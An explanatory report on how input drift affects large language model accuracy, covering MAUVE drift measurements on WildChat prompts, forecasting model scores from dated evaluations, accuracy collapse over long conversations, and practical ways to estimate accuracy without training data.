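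Drift in a supplied passage may matter more than drift in the question. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) studied passages that have changed from the versions in pretraining data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* reports that it found a worst-case decline of 70% in reading comprehension.

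### Does more drift from the fine-tuning data mean worse answers?

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* used fine-tuning data as the reference for measuring drift. Its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with one trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

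They measured drift with MAUVE, which groups embeddings into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two datasets. A value near 1 means the datasets are alike, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96. These are the averages over 192 pairs of datasets:

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Won |
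|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Drift and losses grew together from month to month, but drift predicts losses poorly across months, user groups and regions. User groups had the least drift but almost the highest loss rate, about the same as regions, which had far more drift. A regression fitted to the monthly data would predict slightly fewer losses from a new user group than from a new month, but the new user group actually caused twice as many.

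This contrast comes partly from the design of the tests over time, where both models trained on samples that included the earlier months and so had more in common. The results for user groups are so lopsided that drift may not be the only cause. High-volume users often sent variations of one template, so the rival may have trained on near copies of some test prompts.

Perplexity hardly changed under these shifts, staying closer to its values for random samples than the other measures did. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that little was hard for them to predict. This is a problem for using perplexity to measure drift, because the models still lost most comparisons on prompts from new groups and regions.

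A model's loss rate against a better-prepared model also doesn't measure its accuracy, because it can lose 88% of comparisons and still answer every prompt acceptably.

### Forecasting accuracy from dated scores

If drift builds up over time, readers might be able to judge how far to trust an evaluation by its age. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested this on recent models. They first measured drift in three collections of web text used for pretraining, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Documents grew longer and easier to compress. The mix of words, parts of speech and topics and the average embedding all moved further from their 2013 values almost every year. Within one collection, the embeddings moved about as far as two different collections were from each other in 2013.

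Some of the drift comes from how the text was gathered. The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, started to include many more websites. Machine-written text rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but the trends began long before that.

They then trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of text and tested it on every other year. To allow for some years being harder to predict, they calculated the excess loss:

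excess loss = loss of the model trained on year s − loss of the model trained on year t, both tested on year t

Excess loss corrects for difficulty in the same way as the target drop of Calderon and colleagues. It grew steadily with the number of years between training and test. It was also larger when a model trained on old text predicted newer text, as deployed models always must, than when a model trained on newer text predicted old text.

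To study accuracy, Thomas and colleagues used 12 datasets of dated examples, on tasks such as classifying patents, matching legal citations and answering biomedical questions. They tested 13 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They also ran six of these in a second mode that reasons before answering, and counted those as separate models, for a total of 19. They predicted each model's score in the next period from earlier scores.

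Suppose the shop's model scored 90%, 88%, 87% and 84% in four successive years. The historical mean predicts 87.3% for the fifth year, the latest score predicts 84%, and a straight line through all four predicts 82.5%. Exponential smoothing updates its estimate after each year by mixing it with the new score. With equal weights, the estimate goes from 90% to 89%, 88% and finally 86%, which is the forecast. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

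| Forecast | Next year, MAE | Next month, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 (a pretrained forecasting model) | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Predicting that accuracy will match the latest year's score gives about a third less error than predicting the historical mean. For monthly forecasts, methods that smooth or model the trend do better than the latest score, probably because one month's score is noisier. Using the latest score amounts to a no-drop baseline over time, and it is again hard to beat, since Chronos-2 improved on it by only 0.06 points a year.

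Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, on two of the datasets. Both versions became less accurate from year to year at predicting which paper a scientific passage cites, and more accurate at answering questions about the news. For both tasks, older scores predicted accuracy less well, so the age of an evaluation indicates how large the error might be, but not its direction. A drift measure that rises every year would need a negative slope for one task and a positive slope for the other, even for the same model.

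The paper doesn't explain the two trends. In the citation task, the model chooses among all the papers cited in the source paper, so longer reference lists in recent papers could make the task harder. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, so all of them existed when OpenAI trained the model, and recent events may be better covered on the web.

Many of the other test examples also predate the models, so the forecasts partly reflect how well a model's training covered each year, not how its accuracy changes after release. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates, allows a cleaner test. Forecasting with the latest month's score instead of the historical mean cut the average error from 15.5 to 8.5 points. When Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's training data ended, the same change still cut the error by 39%.

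Old scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a task of sorting research papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical mean in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. A more accurate forecast doesn't always improve the choice. Using the latest monthly score as the forecast gave a 20% lower error than using the historical mean, but led to the best model being chosen less often. Most of the improvement came from reducing errors that all the models shared, which don't affect their ranking.

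Thomas and colleagues never use a drift value to predict a score. Their forecasts need labels from every past period, so they are useful only to a team that labels its traffic regularly.

### When the conversation itself changes the input

In a chat, the input changes even if the user's requests stay the same, because each new prompt includes everything said so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested what this does to accuracy. In its longer experiment, models tracked a budget, an inventory, a laboratory protocol or a schedule over 100 turns, with one question and one exact answer per turn. GPT-4o-mini took part in 30 such dialogues, with these average results:

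| Signal | How it is calculated | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that match the exact one | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Agreement among several answers to the same prompt | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Logical coherence | Absence of contradictions between successive steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Similarity in wording among several replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy collapsed while the replies became more alike. A model with the wrong budget figure can reason coherently from it every time. The study also calculated efficiency and robustness to reworded instructions, but both measures require the correct answer. It ran five standard change detectors on these signals and, in a shorter experiment, tested whether the model was slower to commit to an answer when its own replies stayed in the prompt. None of these gave a reliable early warning across models.

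None of these signals measures input drift. The study also leaves out the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which Entropy Sentinel uses, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning.

A drift measure might have done better here if it covered the whole prompt. In some dialogues the questions never became harder, so a measure of only the latest message should have stayed roughly flat while accuracy fell to about 0.1. But the whole prompt grew to tens of thousands of tokens, far longer than anything in an evaluation set of single questions. A measure of the whole prompt would have detected this growth, although a token count might have worked as well.

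Keeping the input short and familiar prevented most of the loss. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.65 when the prompt contained only a summary of the current state and the new message, compared with 0.09 when it contained the full history. A program calculated these summaries exactly, so summaries written by a model would probably help less. The collapse may also be milder in current models. Even the hardest questions were too easy to calibrate the experiment for Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model.

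### What can a team do without the training data?

The shop can use its labelled evaluation set as the reference and keep it current. It should store each example with its date, the exact instruction and the model version, so it can tell a change in the reviews from a change in the prompt. If it has no recent score, labelling a small random sample may be enough. At 88% accuracy, an estimate from about 170 labelled reviews is off by 2 points on average, the same error as using last year's score in the experiments of Thomas and colleagues.

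Recent labels can also improve the model. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to classify software vulnerabilities. With the number of examples held constant, training on only the latest year's examples raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.6 points.

Between rounds of labelling, the shop could train an assessor, which predicts errors from the input alone. *PredictaBoard* (2025) trains assessors for 41 language models on embeddings of the input text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) predicts success from each question's ratings on 18 kinds of demand and from how hard its answer is to guess. An assessor needs the same labelled examples as a regression on drift, but it can learn which kinds of input cause errors, while the regression relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs do. The assessor can't learn this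 for kinds of input that are missing from the labelled set.

For a new task with no examples, the estimates are very rough. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 written descriptions of tasks and asked it to predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-5's average error was about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 for always predicting the average score. Predicting from embeddings of the descriptions was barely better than predicting the average, with errors of 20 to 21 points. GPT-5's estimates might help a team decide which tasks to test first.

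Researchers have not directly tested drift measures on a current model with a fixed instruction. They would need sets of labelled requests from a dozen or more sources and months, and would measure each set's drift from one labelled evaluation set. They could then compare the predictions from drift with those from the latest score, the no-drop baseline and the model's own confidence. The tests of MetaEvaluator come closest, but they cover only database queries.
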